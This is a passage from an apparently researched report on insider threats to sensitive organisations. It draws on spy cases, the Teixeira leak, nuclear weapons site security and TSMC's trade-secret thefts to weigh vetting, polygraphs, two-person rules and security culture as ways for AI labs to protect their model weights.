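Most people in the latest group had more than one motive. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67, or 55%. The 28% in Herbig's summary is money's share of all the motives she recorded, not the share of people motivated by it.

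The shift in motive from money towards loyalty makes record checks less useful. A credit report can show that an employee is deep in debt, but not what they believe. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a high-level clearance who gave journalists thousands of National Security Agency documents in 2013, said he acted because he opposed mass surveillance, a motive that would not appear in financial or police records. Foreign contacts are also an imperfect clue, because 60% of the latest group volunteered, so there may have been no recruiter to find when they applied for their clearances. Blackmail, which vetting also tries to prevent, has not been any offender's strongest motive since 1980, though Herbig could not interview the offenders and some of her judgements about motive are rough.

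A few people were already working for a foreign state when they entered sensitive government jobs. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez while she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both trained in Cuba in March 1985 and went on to careers in government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years. Cuba also recruited Walter Kendall Myers and told him to look for a job with access to classified information, which he found at the State Department.

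Herbig's tables record whether spies held a clearance when they began spying, but not whether they were already disloyal when vetted, so they don't show how many cases were like Montes's. The cases fit Martin and Mercer's view that deliberate infiltration is less common than insiders turning after they join. But infiltrators may be harder to catch, which would leave them under-represented in any list of known spies.

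### The critical path

If most insiders turn after they join, an employer needs to know what changes before they turn. A widely used model is the "critical path", which the psychologist Eric Shaw and his co-author Sellers set out in a CIA journal in 2015. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* describes four elements that tend to build up in order. A person brings some vulnerability to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary. Stress follows, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a bad review. The person then starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues. Finally, the organisation ignores the behaviour or handles it so badly that the person becomes angrier.

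Shaw and Sellers stress that few people with these vulnerabilities ever harm their employer, and that good management can take someone off the path.

In a 2010 study that they cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had trouble with alcohol. They also report that 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before passing on protected information, and that 80% of offenders in a study of attacks on computer systems had already come to their employer's attention for conduct such as lateness, arguments or security violations. In Herbig's data, at least 68 of 209 people reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems and 44 showed unexplained wealth while they were spying.

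Like CERT's figures on employees who steal as they leave, these figures describe only people who got caught. To know whether a bad experience at work is a warning sign, an employer would also need to know how many loyal employees have one. A poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel with a colleague would each count, and most people go through at least one of those in a few years. Suppose that 92% of spies and 60% of loyal staff had a bad experience. Learning that an employee had one would then raise the odds that they were a spy by only about half, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000.

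Studying only known offenders also gives a distorted view of spies. Someone who drinks, quarrels and breaks rules is easier to catch than a quiet and punctual colleague. After an arrest, investigators also search the offender's life for trouble, and they would find some in most people's lives. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but nobody can establish this from a sample that leaves out undetected spies.

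The account is more convincing as advice to managers than as a way to predict who will betray them. Employers have no control over an employee's divorce, but they can choose how to respond when someone reports a worrying incident. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical computer systems. That is a good reason to plan dismissals carefully, even if most dismissed employees never sabotage anything.

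### What Jack Teixeira's unit knew

Jack Teixeira's supervisors had written records of the kind of warning signs that the critical path describes. He joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in September 2019 and maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. From about February 2022 he posted classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, first as typed summaries and later as photographs of documents, some about a continuing war. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence.

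Vetting had turned up some negative information about him. Prosecutors wrote in 2023 that his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school. Adjudicators considered his whole record and approved him for Top Secret material and SCI access in June 2021. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) concludes that there were grounds for monitoring him more closely than usual. Investigators do not routinely share such details with a person's unit, so his supervisors knew only that he had passed.

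Members of the unit then saw warning signs themselves. In July or August 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira reading intelligence reports he did not need for his work and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. On 15 September somebody saw him copying information onto a sticky note. Supervisors told him to shred it but never checked what was on it or whether he had done so. On 25 October he asked such detailed questions at an intelligence briefing that those present suspected he had been reading secret material, and they ordered him to stop his "deep dives". On 30 January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

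Supervisors recorded the last three incidents in internal memos, but none reached the security officials responsible for investigating. After the January incident, the squadron gave those officials a much milder version of events. The inspector general found that three people who understood their duty to report had deliberately failed to do so. Some in the unit feared that the security office might "overreact". A full report would probably have led officials to restrict his access and could have shortened the leak by several months.

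Besides fear of overreaction, inconsistent reporting rules were an obstacle, and some staff believed that telling a supervisor was enough. Formal discipline for airmen on federal duty, like Teixeira, required coordination with a squadron at a base in Maryland, which witnesses said took extra time. A supervisor could avoid this by writing an informal memo instead.

The unit had also blurred the need-to-know rule. Many staff thought that a Top Secret clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network, although technicians do not need to read what is on a network to keep it running. Managers made this worse by inviting technicians to weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Colleagues then found it harder to say that Teixeira should not be reading such material. An AI lab has the same problem with the engineers who maintain its computing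 clusters, and many labs would regard an open briefing on the latest research as good management.

At night, three-person crews looked after the building, mainly to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones. Nobody monitored what they printed. In group sessions with 199 members of the wing, 80% said their security training was ineffective, and many wanted practical exercises. Members also described following one another through secure doors and leaving classified computers unlocked.

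The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force also tightened its procedures and reminded staff that a clearance and a need to know are separate requirements. Punishing supervisors gives others a reason to report next time, but it may also lead them to report everything and overwhelm the security office with trivial complaints.

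### The polygraph calculation

Some agencies add a polygraph test to the background check. The machine records reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that people react differently when they lie. But truthful people who are anxious can react the same way as liars. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science by the US National Research Council, worked out what would happen if the government used such a test to search for spies.

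The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. It thought real screening was unlikely to be that accurate. At that accuracy, an examiner can still choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

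If the examiner sets the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of the 1,606 suspects is a spy. With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be 99.9% correct.

The result is poor mainly because the base rate of spies is low. When almost everyone is innocent, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Spies are probably much rarer than in the committee's example. In Herbig's latest group, which covers 26 years, 37 people held a clearance when they began spying. Among several million clearance holders, that is less than one known new spy per million a year, although the authorities must have missed some.

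Spies can also prepare for polygraph tests. The committee found reason to worry that trained people can control the reactions the machine measures. Cuba gave Velazquez and Montes practice polygraphs during their 1985 training. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests after he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985.

### The same calculation for a lab

A 1988 federal law bars most private American employers from using polygraphs to screen staff. A lab could still buy software that scores employees' behaviour, or have a panel review their finances and foreign contacts, and the same arithmetic would apply.

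Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, and foreign intelligence services have recruited two of them. The lab's screen catches 80% of recruited employees and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average it flags 1.6 of the two recruits and about 200 of the 1,998 loyal staff, so fewer than 1% of the flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,250 loyal employees.

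Even with 20 recruits, an alarming number for one company, instead of two, the screen would flag 16 recruits and 198 loyal staff, so more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

A second, independent screen of the people flagged, if equally accurate, would leave about 21 suspects, of whom 1.3 on average would be recruits. This would raise the share of correct flags to about 6%, but lower the chance of catching any given recruit from 80% to 64%. Real screens are seldom independent, because two screens may both flag a loyal researcher who travels a lot and has relatives abroad. Doctors handle false alarms by following a cheap test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

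A large lab could easily afford to investigate the roughly 200 cases, which at 20 hours each would occupy two investigators for a year. But a tenth of the staff would have been under suspicion, and some would find out. If one in 20 of the wrongly flagged left as a result, the lab would lose ten people. The two recruits might still be there, because a lab can investigate a thief and still close the case, as Google did with Linwei Ding. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could lower morale and drive away people with rare skills. It also thought that officials who trusted the test too much might relax other precautions.

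### What vetting can achieve without finding spies

Besides catching spies, vetting may discourage them from applying or scare cleared staff into following the rules. The National Research Council thought this plausible for polygraphs but found no direct scientific evidence of it. There are many anecdotes of people confessing during polygraph tests, but the council's committee knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a dummy machine they believe is real. Any deterrent effect would therefore depend on people continuing to believe that the test works. Nobody appears to have measured whether questionnaires and record checks deter anyone.

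Vetting also removes some obvious risks. The case for it is stronger when a check establishes a fact than when it predicts behaviour. Interviews with an applicant's neighbours and former colleagues should expose somebody using a stolen identity, and checks can also establish that an applicant lied about past employment. Glenn Shriver applied to the CIA while hiding his meetings with Chinese intelligence officers, who had paid him $70,000. He never got the job and pleaded guilty in 2010, but it is not publicly known whether the vetting exposed him.

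Debt is much weaker evidence of disloyalty, because many loyal people struggle with it too. No one knows how many spies the system has kept out, because the government can't observe what the people it rejected would have done with access to secrets.

An employer can also use the file from the original investigation to decide whom to watch later. The Teixeira case supports this, although his organisation had such a file and did not use it. The duty to report foreign contacts can help in a similar way, even when people lie, because a false entry is easier to check and prove than disloyalty. Benjamin Bishop, an army contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and changed her name on his disclosure forms to a masculine version. The evidence for these benefits comes from individual cases, and without figures on how many alerts uncover a real problem, outsiders cannot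 tell how often monitoring works.

The National Research Council advised agencies to use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee. The same rule would suit any screening method with uncertain results that a lab adopts. For example, a lab might check whether a flagged researcher's downloads match their project before anyone tells their manager, and delete the flag if the check finds nothing.

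A lab cannot simply ask the government to clear its staff. Clearances are for people who need classified information, and in nearly all cases for US citizens, so many AI researchers could not get one. A lab can order criminal and credit checks with an employee's written consent. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. But a private company cannot search intelligence agencies' files, and neighbours have less reason to talk to its investigators than to a federal agent. Labs that want something close to a clearance would therefore need government help or have to reserve the most intrusive checks for the few people with the most sensitive access, as one proposed standard for AI labs recommends.

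## Nuclear weapons laboratories and plants

The United States reserves its most intrusive checks for a small group of people at its nuclear weapons sites. Three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, develop the weapons for the Department of Energy, and a handful of plants make and store the parts. The laboratories are the closest precedent for an AI lab that has to keep secrets, because they recruit from universities, where people expect to publish and discuss their work, and do a lot of open research alongside secret research. In 1998 the three laboratories employed almost 21,000 people.

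Scientists and security officers at nuclear weapons laboratories have clashed from the start. During the Second World War, the physicist Richard Feynman cracked safes at Los Alamos as a prank, to show how weak they were. According to Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the authorities responded by barring him from some buildings. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a colleague cleared by British security officials, was passing the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

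Secrecy does less harm to a weapons laboratory than it would to an AI lab, because no commercial rival gains when a new rule slows the laboratory's work.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

In the mid-1990s US officials came to believe that China had obtained details of American warheads. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American engineer at Los Alamos. In March 1999 the New York Times described an unnamed Chinese-American scientist at the laboratory as the source of massive leaks. Los Alamos dismissed Lee two days later, and in December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, according to Democracy Now!.

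Investigators learned only around the time of Lee's dismissal that he had copied secret weapons files to an unsecured computer and then to portable tapes, seven of which were missing. They had suspected him for almost three years without searching his office computer. A later Justice Department review, led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, found that investigators had settled on Lee and Los Alamos too early, although the warhead information could have come from many other places.

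Prosecutors did not charge Lee with giving secrets to anyone, but 39 of the counts against him carried a possible life sentence. Judge James Parker refused him bail. For the first weeks, Lee was in solitary confinement except for one hour a week, when he could see his family.

On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to keeping one tape without authorisation, the government dropped the other 58 counts, and Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. In the US District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), Parker calls the crime serious and the length of confinement "not unjust". He also says that the court was "led astray" by the government over bail, and apologises to Lee for the way the government had held him.

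Lee swore that nobody else had seen the tapes, and he agreed to answer questions under oath for ten days. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* defended the deal as the best way to learn what had happened to the files.

The government spent years trying to establish whether Lee was loyal, which was the hardest part of the case, but his copying was much easier to detect. A control that stopped secret files from reaching an unsecured computer would have prevented his offence without anyone having to decide whether he was a spy.

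### The Rudman panel

In March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review security at the laboratories. A four-person panel led by former senator Warren Rudman reported in June after 90 days' work, according to the Arms Control Association. Its report was titled *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) wrote that the Department of Energy had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered. The panel thought the fences and guards were mostly good but was much more critical of staff checks, information protection and defences against foreign spies. It put part of the blame on "a culture of arrogance".

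Inquiries over more than 25 years had already given the department much the same findings. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and officials at headquarters and the laboratories had learned to wait for reformers to leave. A task force proposed reforms in 1990, but they had all but disappeared two years later, after a change of government. In 1996 a deputy secretary drew up another list of reforms, which his successors dropped. According to another chapter of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board report, annual foreign visits to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 over roughly the same period, while spending on counterintelligence fell almost every year.

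The panel found the evidence of Chinese espionage inconclusive about what had been taken and from where, and it accused leaders in Congress and the administration of exaggeration. It also praised the foreign scientists who worked at the laboratories and called the contributions of some "all but irreplaceable".

The panel's main remedy was a new, semi-independent agency to run the weapons sites. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* outlines this proposal. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work in 2000.

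### What the crackdown did to the laboratories

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson tightened the rules across the department. Then, in 2000, two hard drives of weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to investigate. They reported a "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of the laboratory, according to the American Institute of Physics, and a serious risk to its ability to attract and keep the best people. By then, some Asian American groups had urged scientists not to apply. Later in 2000, Congress ordered polygraph tests for about 5,000 more employees of the weapons laboratories, although scientists at Los Alamos strongly opposed them.

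Richardson also set up a commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, which reported in 2002. Hamre thought many of the new measures were "simply misguided or misapplied", according to *Science and Security at Risk* in Issues in Science and Technology. The department had imposed them everywhere, including at laboratories that did no secret work. Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002) reports that scientists and security officials also disagreed about what needed protecting, how much and by what means.

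The commission did not think the crackdown had produced good security. It found that the department had no system-wide way of assessing risks to its assets and that its use of new security technology was "woefully inadequate", according to the American Institute of Physics. *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, the commission's report, recommends that the managers who run the research also be responsible for its security, as they are for safety. Hamre did not want the laboratories to relax security, and told reporters that good science and sound security "are not mutually exclusive" (quoted in Bourge, 2002, *Security imperils research at govt. labs*).

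These reviews are good evidence that the scientists were unhappy but weaker evidence of why. Baker and Hamilton mostly listened to staff and quoted them. Los Alamos had also just been through the Lee prosecution, FBI questioning about the hard drives and a wildfire that destroyed hundreds of local homes, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the new rules. The complaint about blanket rules is the most useful one for an AI lab, because restricting the website team as tightly as the people training the next model would annoy both groups and add little protection.

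### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It was reputed to be one of the most secure places in the country and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other peace activists, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They poured blood on it, hammered at the wall and sang. A single guard arrived about 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

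The alarms worked, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) explains why they made so little difference. The fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months, so an officer inside the building looked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. It showed the intruders, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard the hammering and took it for maintenance, because workmen often turned up at night without warning. The first guard to reach the scene took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

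According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system at Y-12 set off ten times as many false alarms as the old one. Checking every alarm would have taken a guard's whole shift and almost never turned up an intruder. Google's security team had a similar problem with millions of daily file transfers, and an AI lab will have it with any monitoring system that flags too much harmless activity.

Managers had most of the information they needed, including a daily list of broken security equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", a grade that let repairs wait, whereas the Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its own as "critical". Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had reported a fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending an officer to look. Their quarterly reports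 to Washington praised the site's security but drew on the contractors' self-assessments.

The guards' tests were also unreliable. In 2004 the inspector general found that the company guarding Y-12 had compromised mock attacks there for years. Managers told the defenders up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and some participants said they had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so the system could not score them as shot. The company had earned $2.2 million in bonuses on those exercises. In August 2012, a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol car. Investigators found no evidence that anyone intended to cheat but doubted some of the testimony, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

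Rice and her friends were outsiders who wanted to protest, and they stole nothing. An insider would have had an easier time, knowing about the broken camera and the guards' habits. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in and began repairing them, but one of the repaired cameras failed again within days.

### The two-person rule and the Human Reliability Program

Besides using guards, nuclear sites follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with dangerous quantities of unsecured bomb material. Both people must be authorised and understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If an AI lab requires two approvals for access to its weights, the second approver should also be authorised and understand the request well enough to notice if something is wrong.

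If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal, and a site paired people at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. Real conspiracies are much more common because thieves look for accomplices. They made up about a tenth of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. A site can make accomplices harder to recruit by choosing the pairs itself and changing them often.

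A two-person rule can also fail when both people are honest. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. The thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part in the plot, and a court acquitted him. A third approver in another city, with the power to refuse, would have made the kidnappers' job much harder.

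The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers employees who work with weapons or with large amounts of bomb material. They must first get the highest clearance, and are then subject to random drug and alcohol tests. Every year, a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist and security officials review whether they are still fit for the work. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour. A supervisor can take someone off sensitive duties immediately, but this is a precaution and cannot by itself reduce the person's pay.

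That last provision is worth copying. Members of Jack Teixeira's unit kept quiet partly because they thought the security office would overreact. People are more likely to report a colleague who seems drunk or desperate if the likely result is two weeks of other work on full pay.

Most of these checks also cover things a doctor can reasonably assess, such as heavy drinking, so they avoid some of the trouble with screening for disloyalty. But they are very intrusive, and American disability law limits medical examinations of employees to those the job requires. A private AI lab would find it hard to show that such examinations are necessary for anyone but a few people with direct control over weights.

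### How nuclear sites measure culture

The International Atomic Energy Agency published a model of nuclear security culture in 2008. It borrows from Edgar Schein, an American scholar of organisations, who argued that people's visible habits come from beliefs they seldom state. The bottom layer of the model is the belief that a credible threat exists and that security matters. The next layer is principles for making decisions. Above it are management systems, such as training and clear responsibilities, and the everyday behaviour of leaders and staff.

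Later guidance from the agency explains how a site can assess its own security culture. In an anonymous survey, staff rate how far they agree with statements about security at their workplace. The assessors then interview some of them, read documents such as incident logs and watch people work. Differences between groups can reveal problems that the average does not, such as when managers agree that staff can report mistakes without fear but technicians do not.

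Surveys are cheap, but they record only what people are willing to say. Bunn once visited a Russian institute where staff had to pass through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, a neighbouring building released radiation while making medical isotopes, which set off the American detector. Staff turned it off on those days and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, so everybody who worked there knew that a theft would be easier on a Thursday. Those employees might well have said in a survey that their site took security seriously.

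A self-assessment also loses its value when money depends on the result, as Y-12's glowing reports and rigged exercises suggest. There seems to be no public evidence that sites with better survey scores lose less material or fewer secrets.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons from insider cases

Bunn and Sagan collected cases from nuclear sites, armies, banks and intelligence agencies and drew ten lessons, each phrased as a mistake to avoid. Several concern managers who wrongly assume that their own staff are loyal, that background checks are enough or that insiders will not conspire. Insiders committed or helped with every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. In one database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

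Some security controls are weaker than they look. In one study, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, with materials from any hardware shop. Insiders also learn how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, doing maintenance and carrying supplies. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told some members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He does not seem to have harmed any of the plants, and his remarks may have sounded like bad jokes at the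 time. Staff who have to decide alone whether a remark is serious will usually not report it, so a lab needs somebody they can ask informally.

Managers also make rules that nobody follows. Bunn and Sagan quote one specialist's guess that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful, and they advise organisations to look for such rules regularly and abolish them. The advice is sound even if the figure is wrong, because employees who ignore one silly rule get used to ignoring rules.

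Their remaining advice is to prepare for failure as well as try to prevent it, and to consider insiders who may cause harm without meaning to. An AI lab might prepare by deciding in advance whom to call, which keys to cancel and what to tell the government if somebody copies the weights.

### Whether culture changes outcomes

Eugene Habiger, a former head of security at the Energy Department, told Bunn that "good security is 20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". Nobody has measured that split, and the best evidence on culture comes from the related subject of workplace accidents.

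Researchers there study "safety climate", meaning what employees believe their managers' real priorities are when safety conflicts with speed. Michael Christian and colleagues pooled many such studies in 2009 and found that, of the factors they examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries. That link does not show which caused the other, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague hurt may conclude that their managers do not care about safety.

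In 2002, the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published an experiment at a maintenance centre. Researchers regularly asked workers how often their supervisors talked to them about safety, and passed the results to the supervisors and their bosses. In the groups whose supervisors got this feedback, supervisors talked about safety more, workers wore earplugs more often and minor injuries fell. The comparison groups did not change. This is good evidence that managers can alter habits and that habits affect injuries, though it comes from one workplace.

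An AI lab cannot assume that the result carries over to theft. Thieves, unlike workplace hazards, look for the one worker who has stopped paying attention. Workers also have their own reasons to avoid injury, whereas an engineer who props open a door saves time and usually suffers no harm.

Studies of security culture are weaker. W. Alec Cram and colleagues pooled 95 papers in 2019 on why employees follow information security rules, and found that employees' attitudes and their beliefs about what others expected of them were among the strongest predictors. Most such studies ask employees whether they obey the rules, or intend to. People who want to look conscientious will give good answers about both their own behaviour and their workplace, which alone would produce a link between the two. The phishing trials, which recorded what people did, found much smaller effects.

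### Positive deterrence

CERT, the group at Carnegie Mellon that studies insider crime, thinks employers have neglected the simplest part of culture, treating people well. Its approach, which it calls "positive deterrence", consists of fair pay and promotion, honest communication, help with personal problems and supervisors who listen. Employees who feel the organisation supports them should have less reason to take revenge on it and more reason to speak up when something looks wrong.

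Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, tested the idea in two small studies. They first used public sources to rate three real cases of disgruntled insiders. All three insiders felt unsupported by their employer, although two still got on with their colleagues while betraying the organisation. They then surveyed people who ran insider-threat programmes and got 23 usable replies, one per organisation. Where respondents rated support for staff one point higher on a five-point scale, they rated misbehaviour such as computer theft and sabotage about one point lower. The margin of error was wide, from 0.4 to 2.7 points.

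The same person gave both ratings for each organisation, so a respondent who liked their employer may have scored it well on everything. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers used statistical estimates for the missing answers. Misbehaviour could also lead managers to treat everyone more harshly. Moore and colleagues say their result may not hold for other organisations.

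They also built a computer model of a workforce of about 1,000. In the model, a 50% increase in the rate at which unhappy employees became satisfied, combined with a 50% cut in the rate at which satisfied employees became unhappy, reduced insider incidents from about six to three over 20 years. The researchers had assumed that a fixed share of disgruntled staff attack each year, so fewer disgruntled people necessarily produced fewer attacks. The model therefore cannot test whether reducing disgruntlement prevents attacks, but it gives a sense of how large the effect might be if it does.

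*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article by CERT researchers, recommends treating staff fairly in addition to using controls. For example, an employer that monitors staff could give them more say over their own work, and one that punishes breaches could offer a confidential way to appeal. The article also advises investigators to look for evidence of a suspect's innocence as well as guilt, which could have helped in Lee's case.

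The article calls the existing evidence convincing enough to act on. That is fair for general benefits, since research links support at work with better performance and lower turnover, but there is much weaker evidence that support prevents espionage. Supportive managers would have done little to stop Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she got the job. The policy is still a sensible bet for an AI lab because it should help keep researchers from leaving for a rival and taking secrets with them.

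### Proving that a theft did not happen

Suppose that an AI lab has a 5% chance each year of a serious insider theft, and that a culture programme would halve it. The lab's chance of going ten years without a theft is 60% without the programme and 78% with it. Ten years without a theft are only about 1.3 times as likely with the programme, so they are very weak evidence that it worked.

Comparing many labs does not help much. To have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, researchers would need about 900 combined years of records from labs with the programme and another 900 from labs without it. Twenty labs would take 90 years to accumulate those records. The calculation also assumes that labs notice every theft, but an inventory that would reveal missing uranium would not reveal copied weights, because the originals stay in place.

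*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews AI tools for detecting insider threats at nuclear sites. It warns that there are too few known incidents to train or test these tools properly, so developers rely on substitute measures that may not predict real performance.

A lab can still count frequent events, as Zohar did with minor injuries. It could track how many people let a stranger follow them through a door, how often staff approve access requests without asking questions, and how quickly they report mistakes. But the number of small failures does not always indicate the risk of a large one. BP's Texas City refinery had a good personal injury record before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, and a later inquiry found that the company had relied too much on that record.

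Bunn and Sagan recommend realistic tests but acknowledge that they are difficult at a nuclear site. A staged theft could end with a guard shooting someone, and guards who know about the test in advance will behave better than usual. Such tests are easier at an AI lab, where the worst likely result is embarrassment. A security engineer with an ordinary researcher's access can try to copy a dummy file the size of the real weights without telling the people who monitor the network.

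## Chip makers: TSMC and ASML

Unlike the nuclear weapons laboratories, chip makers have commercial rivals, and for decades they have had to protect manufacturing secrets while keeping up with those rivals. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those AI labs use. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print the finest patterns on them. Both companies have lost secrets to their own engineers despite strict security.

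### Process knowledge and algorithmic secrets

A factory builds chips in layers on silicon discs, in about a thousand steps. At each step engineers choose materials, temperatures and timings. If each of 1,000 steps spoils one chip in 1,000, only about 37% of the chips work, compared with about 90% if each step spoils one in 10,000. Chip makers find good settings through years of trial and error, and a competitor who copies them can skip much of that work.

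Individual secrets can be small details. In a 2025 ruling on one of TSMC's cases, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court listed confidential information that included the thickness of protective layers, the contents of cleaning solutions and quality figures for individual plants.

An AI lab's algorithmic secrets are much like a chip maker's process secrets. A training recipe also combines many small choices that the lab tested at great expense. A chip maker cannot lock its process away, because thousands of engineers each know a few things worth stealing and need them every day. An AI lab has the same problem with its researchers.

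The parallel is weaker in two respects. A chip recipe is tuned to particular machines, so a rival with other equipment has to redo part of the work, whereas a training method usually works on anybody's computers. Chip secrets also stay useful longer, while few AI training methods from 2023 would be worth stealing today. In 2026 TSMC asked the same court to protect documents about a 0.13-micron process, which dates from the early 2000s, arguing that a competitor could still use them to greatly shorten its learning curve.

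### How TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets got out

Chen Li-ming, a TSMC engineer, left to join the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan. The subsidiary's Japanese parent supplies TSMC with etching machines, which carve patterns into chips. TSMC was choosing equipment for its 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time, and Chen wanted his new employer to win more of the orders.

Chen Li-ming asked former colleagues for help. In August 2023 he met Wu Ping-chun, who still worked at TSMC, in a meeting room at the company's headquarters. According to Domino Theory, which summarises the court's findings, Wu opened a confidential file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen. Another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, did the same at a private home in May 2025, using a remote connection to TSMC's systems. From May 2024 onwards, a third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, sent Chen Li-ming pictures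 of files, having logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's password.

Wu and Ko didn't need to copy or send a file, so software that looks for large transfers would not have detected them. Rules that keep phones out of a factory don't help in a visitors' meeting room or in somebody's home. The borrowed password was a different kind of failure, closer to Linwei Ding leaving his badge with his intern at Google. Lending a password probably seemed like an ordinary favour, but it put the wrong name in TSMC's records.

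TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It has not said publicly which irregularities exposed the engineers. A photograph leaves no trace on a network, but a company can record who opened a file and when. An engineer who opens files unrelated to his current task may stand out.

Prosecutors charged Wu, Ko and Chen Li-ming in August 2025 but did not charge Chen Wei-chieh until January 2026. Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work laptop when he learned of the investigation, according to a detention ruling by the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2026). The ruling lists other evidence that survived, including chat messages and TSMC's records of employees' accounts. A lab that opens an investigation should therefore stop scrapping the affected teams' laptops immediately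 and keep its logs where employees can't reach them.

### The verdicts and the National Security Act

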